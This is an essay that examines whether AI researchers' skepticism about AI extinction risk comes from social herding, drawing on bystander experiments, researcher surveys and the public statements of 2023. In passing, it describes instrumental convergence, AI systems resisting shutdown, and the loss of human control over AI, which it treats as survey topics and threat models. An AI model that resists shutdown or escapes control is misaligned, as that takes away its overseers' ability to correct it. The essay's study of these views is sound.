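Yudkowsky attributes the students' inaction to pluralistic ignorance, in which each student tries not to look panicky and takes the others' calm at face value. But the students who hadn't reported the smoke said afterward that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapor, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

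The students may have been hiding their fear, from themselves or from the experimenters. But Grace (2021), who led the survey of researchers that Yudkowsky cited, points out that Latané and Darley leaned toward another explanation, that people who see calm faces around them are less likely to interpret smoke as dangerous. In an earlier experiment by Latané and Darley, participants heard someone having a seizure in another room, and those who thought others could hear it too were much less likely to help. Embarrassment doesn't explain this result very well, because nobody could see what the participants did.

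If researchers resemble the students and Yudkowsky's explanation is right, skeptics who are promised anonymity should reveal unease they had been hiding. If Latané and Darley's explanation is right instead, the promise should bring out no hidden unease.

### People who ignore fire alarms

Yudkowsky said that people obey fire alarms even when they ignore smoke, but Grace replied that they often ignore alarms too. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added an alarm, a woman on her own got up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed in their seats. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left promptly once someone in a fire warden's vest told them to go. Ten people died when a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals.

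Grace also collected a month of tweets from people who were ignoring alarms in airports, hospitals and dormitories. The tweets are weak evidence of how often this happens, because hardly anyone tweets about an alarm that everybody obeyed. The films are short, and the rerun was never written up. Still, her examples show that an alarm doesn't reliably free a group from embarrassment. She suspects that alarms work mostly by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, and leading people to expect that some authority will be annoyed if they stay.

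Grace called the idea behind Yudkowsky's argument the "fear shame hypothesis", meaning that people everywhere are less cautious than they should be because they expect others to judge them for being afraid. She took it seriously but doubted that it leads to paralysis. In her experience, when a room starts to smell of smoke, someone casually asks whether anyone else has noticed, someone else sniffs and says yes, and a third person goes to look. People joke about it to avoid seeming frightened, which slows them down, but their concern still rises if the smoke gets worse. She thought that society handles most dangers in roughly this way, with a bias toward nonchalance that people should try to correct for.

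She gave examples from outside the laboratory. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a handful of people. It grew despite opposition from other scientists and led to the Asilomar conference of 1975. Even with AI, the median researcher in a survey she helped run put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5 percent, although nothing like a fire alarm had gone off.

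In these cases, people listened to the worriers. Dangers that a group dismissed would be harder to remember, so we can't use the list to estimate how often the process works. But Yudkowsky had described people who would sit in the smoke until the end, and a few successes are enough to show that groups sometimes respond to the danger.

Grace wasn't sure that fear had much to do with it, either. She thought it would feel just as hard to walk out of the room if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window, or to wear a cape in public, though neither would make her look frightened. She borrowed a friend's word, "groupstruck," for anyone hampered by being observed. If she is right, a researcher might keep quiet about AI risk merely because it is odd to bring up at lunch, and it would be just as hard to say the danger is exaggerated in a group where everyone expects disaster.

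The experiment also doesn't show that the groups were the ones who were wrong, since there was no fire. Perhaps people are too jumpy alone and company steadies them. Grace thought that the groups in these experiments probably did underreact, but she noted that people often worry about groups panicking. When she polled her Twitter followers, a fair number said they felt pressure to be cautious more often than pressure not to be.

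### From the waiting room to the laboratory

Someone who watched only the groups of three could not have known that they were herding, because eight groups of calm students might simply have recognized that the vapor was harmless. Latané and Darley could say more because they had also watched students alone in the same room with the same smoke. Machine learning has no such comparison, because there is no group of competent researchers who learned the subject without meeting any colleagues. People who diagnose herding have therefore usually had only the researchers' lack of concern as evidence.

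The students also had only a few minutes, whereas researchers have argued about AI risk in print for years and can think about it in private. That gives Grace's slow process time to operate. It also gives people time to form camps, and Grace observed that someone who voices a fear shared by their own side gets support from it and is mocked only by people they don't care about. Once camps have formed, it is misleading to picture a single room where everyone is afraid to be the first to stand up, because in one camp it is embarrassing not to show fear.

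Even the basic finding may not apply to many other situations. The podcast Skeptoid describes a later study of video recordings of real public conflicts, in three places with different levels of crime. At least one bystander intervened about 90 percent of the time, and intervention was most likely when the most people were present. A crowd of thirty may produce one helper even if each member is less likely to help than he would be alone, so the result contradicts the smoke experiment less directly than it seems to. A fight is also much harder to mistake for something harmless than a wisp of vapor is. AI risk resembles the vapor in that respect, which is the best reason to think the experiment applies to it at all.

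### Five predictions that could fail

The herding diagnosis becomes testable once its defenders say which mechanism they have in mind and what they would expect to see.

| Prediction | Mechanism | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sound more worried in anonymous answers than in signed ones | Self-censorship, reputational herding | The answers are about the same |
| Researchers think their colleagues are less worried than they really are | Pluralistic ignorance | Their guesses are accurate or too high |
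| Concern rises when the stigma falls, without new evidence about AI | Fear of disapproval in general | Concern changes only when the evidence does |
| People with secure jobs speak up first | Reputational herding | Job security makes no difference |
| People who dismiss the risk can't restate the argument for it | Copying a view without assessing it | They restate it as well as worried people do |

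Surveyors have asked researchers about several of these matters, but comparing anonymous survey answers with what people say on conference stages isn't enough to test the first prediction, because different people answer surveys and give talks. A better test would put the same question to one group of researchers and ask a randomly chosen half to sign their answers. If those who signed expressed more worry than those who answered anonymously, the pressure would be to sound worried rather than skeptical.

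To test the second, an experimenter could measure the error, then tell half of the researchers what their colleagues had really answered and later ask everyone to say publicly how worried they are. If researchers had been keeping quiet because they misjudged each other's views, those who learned the truth should speak more freely than the rest. If they don't, the mistake was real but had little to do with their silence.

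A clean case for the third is hard to find, because almost anything that lowers the stigma is also evidence about the danger. When a famous scientist says that AI might kill everyone, worrying becomes more respectable, but people also learn that somebody well informed is worried. A better case might be a foundation starting to fund safety research generously, which would give the subject prestige without teaching anyone anything about the danger. But researchers would then have a reason to sound worried whether they were or not, so the test would have to use anonymous answers.

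Grace suggests a neater way to test whether fear of seeming afraid keeps people from acting. She imagines someone leaving the smoky room and saying, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." If people stay because they don't want to look fearful, saying this should make it harder to leave. Grace thinks it would make leaving easier, because leaving would seem less like a demand that everyone follow. An experimenter could invite researchers to sign a warning about AI and tell a random half that it was meant for people who are more cautious than most. More signatures from that half would be evidence against the fear shame hypothesis.

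The fourth prediction reverses depending on which kind of herding is diagnosed. If researchers stay quiet because they fear for their careers, tenured and retired ones should speak up first. Geoffrey Hinton fits this version, since he was 75 when he left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI. But if researchers dismiss the danger because they can't bear to think badly of their life's work, as Bengio suspected of himself, those with the longest careers should speak up last. Anyone who would accept either result as confirmation is again using an explanation that fits any behavior. The test also requires a count of everyone who spoke up, because journalists quote famous people, who tend to have secure jobs.

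The last prediction is about whether skeptics examined the argument for AI risk before rejecting it. Skeptical and worried researchers could both write summaries of the argument, and judges who didn't know the writers' opinions could score them. If the worried researchers did no better, many people on both sides would seem to have borrowed their views. A low score wouldn't prove that a skeptic was a conformist, since she might have reasonably relied on a colleague who had studied the argument. People can also learn an argument well in order to defend an opinion they already share with their friends, so a high score wouldn't completely rule out conformity. But consistently high scores among skeptics would make it much harder to say that they had never thought about the argument.

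None of these results would settle the matter alone. A defender of the herding diagnosis who predicted all five in advance and was right about four would have a strong case. If he was right about none, he should admit that he had misjudged his colleagues.

### The spring of 2023

In 2017, Yudkowsky made a prediction that events could prove wrong. He wrote that there would never be a time before the end when everyone could see that it was acceptable to call artificial general intelligence imminent, and could act on this without fear of looking stupid. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

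That seems to be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it first appears. The statement was about extinction, and a person could sign it while believing that AGI was fifty years away. Also, not everyone accepted that the worry was respectable. *Nature* complained in June that talk of AI destroying humanity suited the technology companies' agenda. That month, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend all our time debating extinction by superintelligence. Yudkowsky had expected some leaders of the field to keep saying such things until the end.

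His prediction also allowed for an exception, that the signs might become so blatant "very soon before the end" that people would feel able to say AGI was ten years off. Since nobody knows when the end is, anyone who wants to defend the prediction can always say that it must be near. Setting that exception aside, it seems fairest to say that alarm became more respectable than he expected, but the general agreement he thought impossible did not develop.

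Grace's picture of gradually escalating concern fits these months better. In March an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, in early May Hinton left Google, and at the end of May a large group of eminent people signed a joint statement. But her model is compatible with many histories. Whether concern rose over twenty years or twenty weeks, she could have called it a slow and biased discussion that worked in the end. The model excludes little besides complete paralysis and sudden unanimity, so it was unlikely to be proved wrong.

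The herding diagnosis depends on why so many people spoke up that spring. One explanation is that the stigma fell. Hinton had gone first, and the organizers of the statement released the early signatures together, so no one had to sign alone. This is what we would expect if researchers had been hiding their fears.

The other answer is that the evidence changed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and GPT-4 on March 14, eleven weeks before the statement. Someone who had thought machines were decades away from conversing and reasoning like this had good reason to revise her opinion, whatever her colleagues thought. Bengio says the new systems changed his mind.

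We can't tell from the dates which answer is right, because both changes happened within a few months and each contributed to the other. Better systems made it less embarrassing to be worried. Hinton's resignation made worry more respectable, and it also gave people who trusted his judgment a new reason to think the danger was real. Some signers may have been herding *toward* alarm, since by the end of May a researcher who signed and turned out to be wrong would have shared the mistake with very distinguished colleagues.

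To tell whether falling stigma or new evidence changed what researchers said, someone would need to have asked the same researchers in confidence, before ChatGPT and again after the statement, how dangerous they thought AI was. Falling stigma would better explain the change if their private fears had been high all along, and new evidence would if those fears rose as the systems improved. Comparing researchers who had seen GPT-4 before its release with those who had not would also help, because the first group received the evidence early but faced the same stigma.

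Many skeptics were badly wrong about how quickly AI would improve, but this doesn't prove that they were following the herd. People who think for themselves also make mistakes, and often the same ones if they have seen the same evidence. For instance, the cycles of failed hype that Krueger described could have led thousands of researchers independently to the same wrong forecast.

If skeptics about AI made their forecasts by copying one another, the pattern of their errors should show it. Researchers who worked together would have made more similar forecasts than strangers with the same training and information, and would have changed them at about the same time, even when only some of them had seen the new results. A wrong forecast alone does not show herding. Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, Yudkowsky's examples of failed forecasters, were both wrong about work they were about to do themselves,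 and nobody supposes that Wright doubted flight to fit in with those who laughed at it.

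## Do researchers report hiding their views?

People who attribute the skepticism to herding rely on researchers' own reports of social pressure. Several well-known people in the field remember when it was embarrassing to take AGI seriously. But hardly any of them say they hid their opinions, and most of the ridicule they describe was for thinking AGI was possible, not for thinking it was dangerous.

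### Memories of the lunatic fringe

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and later became chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. He told TIME in 2023 that more than two decades earlier he had forecast a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He said Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both "thought I was pretty crazy." On Google DeepMind's podcast, the host, Hannah Fry, said Legg had been talking about AGI since it was, in his words, "the lunatic fringe."

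People evidently laughed at Legg, but he didn't hide his views. He gave his forecast in an online interview in 2011, and he brought up AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers" and he wanted colleagues who were comfortable with it. A company that hires this way will fill up with people who take AGI seriously, even if none of them copies a colleague's views. By 2023 about 600 people, roughly a quarter of DeepMind's employees, had joined an internal AGI group that Legg started.

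His story doesn't suggest that Hinton and Bengio were pretending, either. They thought his forecast was wrong until 2023, when they changed their minds.

Sam Altman's recollection comes closer to describing fear. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder*, quotes him as saying that in 2014 people were "afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start an AGI project. Dyos also paraphrases him as saying that pursuing AGI could have ruined a career, but quotes only the word "cancelable" from him on this point.

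Altman was describing other people's behavior about a decade later, and founders of successful companies often like to recall that nobody believed in them. He also wanted to build AGI, and the people who avoided him may have thought he was a crank and not wanted to be seen with him. That stigma would discourage enthusiasts as much as worriers, but it would hurt the worriers' case in particular, because they can't warn about AGI without admitting that someone might build it.

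Ilya Sutskever did talk to Altman, who caught him in a hallway at a conference and invited him to dinner. Sutskever left Google to co-found OpenAI. In a profile reposted by AIPressRoom, the journalist, not Sutskever, describes AGI at that time as "a prospect that few took seriously." His career didn't suffer. He became OpenAI's chief scientist, and after he left in 2024, his new safety company raised $1 billion within about three months.

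Legg, Altman and Sutskever all took a risk on AGI and succeeded, so their memories may understate the pressure. Magazines don't profile graduate students who dropped the subject because their supervisors laughed at it. Still, these reports establish only that before about 2015, people in the field faced some penalty for saying that AGI might be near, and that some of those who thought so probably kept it to themselves.

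There are fewer reports of researchers hiding their views about the danger itself. Yampolskiy's anecdote about research funding is one, but it isn't about himself. Bengio does describe his own experience, but he blames a painful thought rather than fear of his colleagues. Finding out how much opinion the field as a whole was hiding required asking many researchers.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues thought

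*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, about controversies in their field. The survey ran in May and June of 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a four-point scale with no neutral option, then chose one of five ranges for the percentage of their colleagues they thought would agree. Comparing the two answers tests for pluralistic ignorance.

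The published results cover only 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey, those who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5 percent of the researchers who met that standard. Americans were overrepresented and Chinese researchers underrepresented, and more than a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter.

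Fifty-eight percent agreed that understanding AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. Respondents' average guess at how many of their colleagues would agree was within two percentage points of that figure. If the field in 2022 had been full of people who cared about AGI but thought they were alone, we would expect the guesses to have been far too low.

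However, this test was easy to pass, because people who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near 50 percent, as Michael and colleagues point out, and the right answer was near 50 percent. The respondents were also heavy users of Twitter, where researchers often argue about AGI, so they may have known more about their colleagues' opinions than others in the field. Someone could also judge correctly how many colleagues take AGI seriously but misjudge how many are afraid of it.

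The survey did find that respondents badly misjudged their colleagues' views on some questions. Only 17 percent thought that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but their average guess was that 47 percent of respondents thought so. Researchers who doubted in 2022 that bigger models would be enough were therefore in a large majority, and probably didn't know it. If any opinion was hidden on this question, it was that of people who expected less from AI. Respondents also underestimated, by more than 15 points, how many of their colleagues thought NLP was good for the world. If researchers had been concealing their gloom, respondents should have overestimated that number.

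The researchers do seem to have kept criticism to themselves on one subject, the scientific value of work in their field. Two thirds agreed that most research in the field was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than they had guessed would agree. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who think poorly of the field's standards may be less likely to say so in public. Comparing researchers' views with their guesses about their colleagues' views can therefore detect criticism that people don't voice.

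The statement closest to the argument over AI risk was that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed. That is a large minority, and some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison than nuclear war. But 64 percent rejected the claim that such a catastrophe was even plausible, in answers their colleagues would not see.

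Michael and colleagues describe those answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior," because people may agree with a statement to show which camp they belong to. People can do this even when they answer privately. Still, fear of colleagues explains a private answer less well than it explains a remark on a conference stage.

### Five percent, in confidence

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the long-run effects of AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) emailed people who had published at six leading venues. They described the survey only vaguely so that strong feelings about AI risk wouldn't affect who opened it. They also offered $50 and promised to anonymize the results. About 15 percent of the people they reached took part, or 2,778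 researchers.

Random groups answered different versions of the question about extinction. The outcome in each version was "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

| What might cause that outcome | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) | Range covered by the middle half of answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 19 points |
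| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 19.9 points |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. In a separate question, put to nearly everyone, respondents divided 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that could outperform people at every task. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

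None of these figures is precise. Losing control of AI is only one way AI might cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet the median probability researchers gave it was twice as high. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted himself, but the wording clearly mattered. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. Many respondents may write "5" to mean "probably not."

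Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform them at everything, which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism that would cause it.

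Dietterich is right that the question with five outcomes includes an instruction to assume that such machines will exist. But the extinction questions in the table don't include that assumption, and two of the three also had a median of 5 percent, so the assumption can't explain that figure. His complaint that nobody was doing a careful risk analysis is harder to answer. Katja Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers think extinction is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. That is a good reason to ask it, but it doesn't make the answers good estimates.

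Dietterich's refusal may matter more than his argument, because if skeptics were more likely than worried researchers to discard the survey, the true median is lower than 5 percent. A vague invitation doesn't prevent this, since Dietterich refused after seeing the questions. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that participants differed from nonparticipants and found nothing that would change the results much. Other surveys also suggest that any error is modest. Grace and colleagues report that a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers produced a median of 2 percent for the extremely bad outcome, and that AI experts in a 2022 forecasting study put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent.

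For all their faults, the surveys do offer some evidence about self-censorship. If many researchers dismissed the danger in public while secretly expecting disaster, a promise of anonymity should have brought out a good many high numbers. It brought out some, since one researcher in ten gave the extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 25 percent. But 42 percent put it below 5 percent. And when Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent." (This is an explanation of other people's beliefs too, and the question didn't require anyone to refute those beliefs first.)

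These respondents had no audience to impress. A very cautious person might not have trusted the promise, since the link arrived in a personal email, but most people who fear their colleagues' judgment would still answer a questionnaire honestly. The respondents' skepticism is therefore hard to explain as self-censorship or reputational herding, though an information cascade could still explain it.

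The surveys also show that the field's best-known voices reveal little about what other researchers think. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey agreed with neither. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity is hardly a skeptic, but she has no dramatic view to hide either. If she doesn't discuss the subject at work, she may just have nothing definite to say about it.

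### Before and after ChatGPT

The AI Impacts surveys come close to testing whether so many researchers spoke up in the spring of 2023 because stigma had fallen or because they had new evidence. Researchers answered one survey in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the next in October 2023, five months after hundreds of eminent people signed the statement on extinction.

In between, researchers' combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but researchers didn't become more afraid. The median answers about extinction stayed the same and the means hardly moved. On the question with five outcomes, the average probability of an extremely bad result fell from 14 percent to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent to 38 percent.

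So the field's public tone changed a lot, while its private estimates stayed about the same. We would expect this if stigma had been keeping people quiet, but not if ChatGPT had frightened AI researchers in general.

This comparison deserves only limited weight. The two surveys reached different people, and only 149 researchers answered the main extinction question in 2022. The 2023 survey also covered four more venues, though researchers from the original two gave answers similar to those from the other four. Most importantly, the people who signed the statement were a small part of the field. They could all have changed their minds because of new evidence, as Bengio did, without affecting the median of a survey of thousands. The comparison does support the herding diagnosis to the extent that a fair amount of moderate worry existed in 2022 and wasn't widely heard, but it gives no reason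 to think that the people who voiced skepticism then didn't mean it.

### What worries researchers most

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a 2025 survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The researchers answered in their own words, and Karanam sorted the answers by hand. Of the 3,718 answers the team analyzed, 10.6 percent mentioned malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse, 8.8 percent misinformation and only 3.4 percent existential risk.

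Another 4 percent mentioned alignment and control, and 1 percent mentioned people losing their agency to AI. An answer could fall under more than one heading, so at most 8.4 percent of researchers named any of these three. More people volunteered a worry about hype or the public misunderstanding AI than about extinction. One respondent, whose main concern was what bad actors would do with AI, specifically said they were not worried about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI."

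An open question avoids Dietterich's objection because it doesn't suggest extinction to respondents. But Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not," goes too far in answering whether researchers are concerned. The team asked what worried researchers *most*, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can still worry more about deepfakes.

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues listed eleven troubling scenarios, and 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The two surveys therefore found fairly similar worries among researchers, and differ mainly in their questions.

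The London survey is evidence against the claim that much of the field is very worried about extinction but afraid to say so at work. Outsiders asked researchers an open question, which gave them a good chance to mention that worry, and very few did. The survey can't rule out that many researchers have a milder worry about extinction, which they rank well below their other worries and seldom mention.

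### Who holds back now

The stigma that Legg and Altman remember was attached to AGI, and it can't have survived in the same form now that the largest companies in the field openly say they are building it. But some people worried about AI risk still tone down what they say. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, criticizes them for it in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025).

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that a future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and went on to talk about superintelligence wiping people out, in a process that could start within three years. If Soares is right about what the guests believed, this is a case of pluralistic ignorance. He admits that others have suggested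 to him that officials say what they think their supporters want to hear, in which case the official was performing.

The guests may not have been afraid of anything, either. Soares had argued with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. He had wanted the bill to mention extinction openly. The friend thought it had failed because it was already slightly too controversial, and that a milder version might have passed. Someone who reasons like this chooses the words she expects to work. She leaves a false impression of what she thinks, but she isn't protecting her career, so this isn't the kind of self-censorship that matters for the herding diagnosis.

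Soares also reports that when he and Yudkowsky asked people to endorse their book, most elected officials declined to comment, although some of them praised it in private. Private praise from someone who won't repeat it in public is a very clear sign of a hidden opinion, but these were politicians, not researchers. Most people who work in AI declined as well, and their silence is much harder to interpret. Some may have agreed with the book but worried about their employers. Others may have thought it was wrong and seen no point in a quarrel, or not had time to read it. Soares was trying to show that the world is ready for blunt talk, and he says his evidence is filtered in some ways.

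His advice shows how researchers could come to feel pressure to hide skepticism instead. When somebody dismisses the danger, he recommends asking what they think they know that the Nobel laureates, the heads of the labs and the most cited researchers don't. This is a fair reply to someone who has just claimed that no serious expert is worried, but as a general habit it encourages deference to famous people. A junior researcher with a decent objection might well keep it to herself.

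Whether a researcher hides her views will depend on where she is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The gap doesn't show that opinion in general had moved, because the audience had chosen to come, the wording was slightly different, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. But anyone there with the typical AI researcher's view would have been an outlier and might have hesitated to say so.

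Critics who care more about the industry's present harms say they are the ones punished for speaking out. Their best-known example is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. She says the company fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. An employer that dislikes public criticism of its products could silence people who fear extinction as easily as people who object to bias or hype. This pressure makes researchers less critical of the company, but not more skeptical about AI risk in particular. Some companies' leaders talk about the risk themselves, and employees there who think it is nonsense may have to be tactful about saying so.

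Even the people who run the surveys face some of this. Organizations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes extinction from AI seriously, have partly funded AI Impacts, and critics have used this to cast doubt on its results. Grace told Scientific American that she could "probably denounce EA or something," but said she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. The critics in the same article, including Dietterich and van Erven, gave their names, so whatever pressure skeptics faced at the time didn't stop senior ones from speaking to a magazine.

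### Correcting the count

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 40 are alarmed about AI and 60 are not. Half of the alarmed researchers keep quiet because they fear what their colleagues would think, and everyone else says what they believe. An outsider hears from 20 alarmed researchers and 60 skeptical ones, and concludes that 25 percent of the field is alarmed when the real figure is 40 percent.

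If he then learns about the silence, he should add the twenty hidden worriers to his count, but he has no reason to dismiss the sixty skeptics as conformists, since in this example all of them are sincere. A researcher's report of hiding her own alarm is evidence about how many people are missing from the public argument and which side they would have taken. To show that a particular skeptic doesn't mean what she says, someone would need evidence about her, such as a private remark that contradicts her public ones.

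The correction also has to account for skeptics who stay silent. If a third of them keep quiet, perhaps because they work at a lab whose leaders warn about extinction, the outsider hears twenty alarmed voices and forty skeptical ones. He should then raise his estimate of the alarmed share from a third to 40 percent, which is a much smaller change. Nobody has measured how many researchers on each side stay silent in machine learning. The surveys asked researchers only what they think about the danger, and measuring silence would also require asking what they have said about it in front of colleagues.

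The twenty worriers may still have influenced the sixty by staying silent. A skeptic who never hears a colleague express doubt will feel surer of her position than she should and have less reason to examine it. She can then honestly estimate the risk at 1 percent in an anonymous survey without ever having worked through the argument that it is higher.

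## Have the skeptics engaged with the arguments?

A researcher who puts the risk at 1 percent in an anonymous survey may have studied the case for worrying and found a flaw in it, or she may never have looked at it. The surveys don't show which, because they collected estimates but not reasons. Defenders of the herding diagnosis say that many skeptics never looked at the case, so explaining their skepticism as herding doesn't evade any reasons they gave.

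Whether skeptics have examined the arguments is a factual question, and their disagreement doesn't answer it. Someone who thinks worried researchers expect computers to wake up and hate people doesn't know the argument. Someone who has heard it but can't restate it in a form its supporters would accept probably hasn't thought about it much. A skeptic who gives no reason for rejecting it when asked may not have one. Failing to volunteer a reason is weaker evidence of not having one. Russell complained that the AI100 panel gave no argument for its remark about superhuman robots, but nobody had asked the panel for one.

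Yampolskiy comes close to assuming that anyone well read on AI risk must be convinced by the arguments. On that assumption, no one who is still a skeptic could count as having engaged with them.

Familiar objections are harder to judge. Suppose a researcher says that people can always turn off a dangerous system. If she has never heard the standard reply, that the system would have a reason to prevent this, she doesn't know the subject well. If she has heard it but thinks nobody would build a system that pursues goals so single-mindedly, she has engaged with it, whether or not she is right. A survey that records only her belief that people can turn the system off can't distinguish these cases.

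### A vocabulary test

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tries to measure how much AI experts know about the arguments. Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Two thirds were academics and about 9 percent were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was doing the research. Every average Field gives for the safety researchers' beliefs is a multiple of one seventh, so it seems only seven of them answered those questions.

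Respondents rated how well they knew four AI safety ideas and four ordinary machine learning ideas, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well." The table shows the share of respondents who chose the lowest two ratings for the safety ideas and for the two harder machine learning ideas.

| Idea | Rough meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
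| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data | 43% |
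| Markov random fields | A way to represent probabilities for many connected variables | 41% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here because it is the reason to expect a system to resist being shut down. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 percent of the experts had heard of it, but that doesn't match the table. In the table, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it. The 21 percent are those who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount. Anyone who reads only the abstract will therefore think the experts knew less than they did.

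The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the safety ideas. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," compared with 41 percent of the rest. People who knew less about instrumental convergence were more inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

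The safety researchers in the sample account for some of the pattern. About 26 respondents counted as familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of them trusted the off switch. None of the seven safety researchers can have trusted it, because their average was too low. If all seven were among the 26, about four of the other 19 (21 percent) trusted it, and the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 20.

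A bigger problem is that people can know an idea without knowing its name. Most people who train AI models routinely do something close to empirical risk minimization, yet 43 percent of these experts had at most heard the phrase. And 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Some of them must have agreed without knowing even a little about the term.

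Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even if everyone who knew something about instrumental convergence agreed, most of those who didn't must have agreed too. But the statement was easy to accept. Forty-three percent said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents accepted both statements. A person can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to look into it.

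The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. It would be hasty for a skeptic to conclude from this that alarm comes from not understanding how the systems work, just as it would be hasty to attribute skepticism to ignorance of the safety literature.

### Which came first

People who find AI risk plausible have more reason to read about it than people who find it silly, so knowing the arguments could be a result of belief rather than its cause. Believers in astrology know more about it than doubters do because their belief led them to learn it. Their greater knowledge doesn't suggest that doubters would change their minds if they learned more.

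If researchers who find the argument plausible are more likely to read further, that alone could produce a strong correlation between reading the literature and being worried. Suppose 100 researchers hear a one-minute summary of the argument, and 40 find it plausible. Half of those 40 then read the literature, as do a tenth of the other 60, and the reading changes nobody's mind. The readers are now 20 worried researchers and six skeptics, so 77 percent of those who have read the literature are worried, compared with 27 percent of those who haven't.

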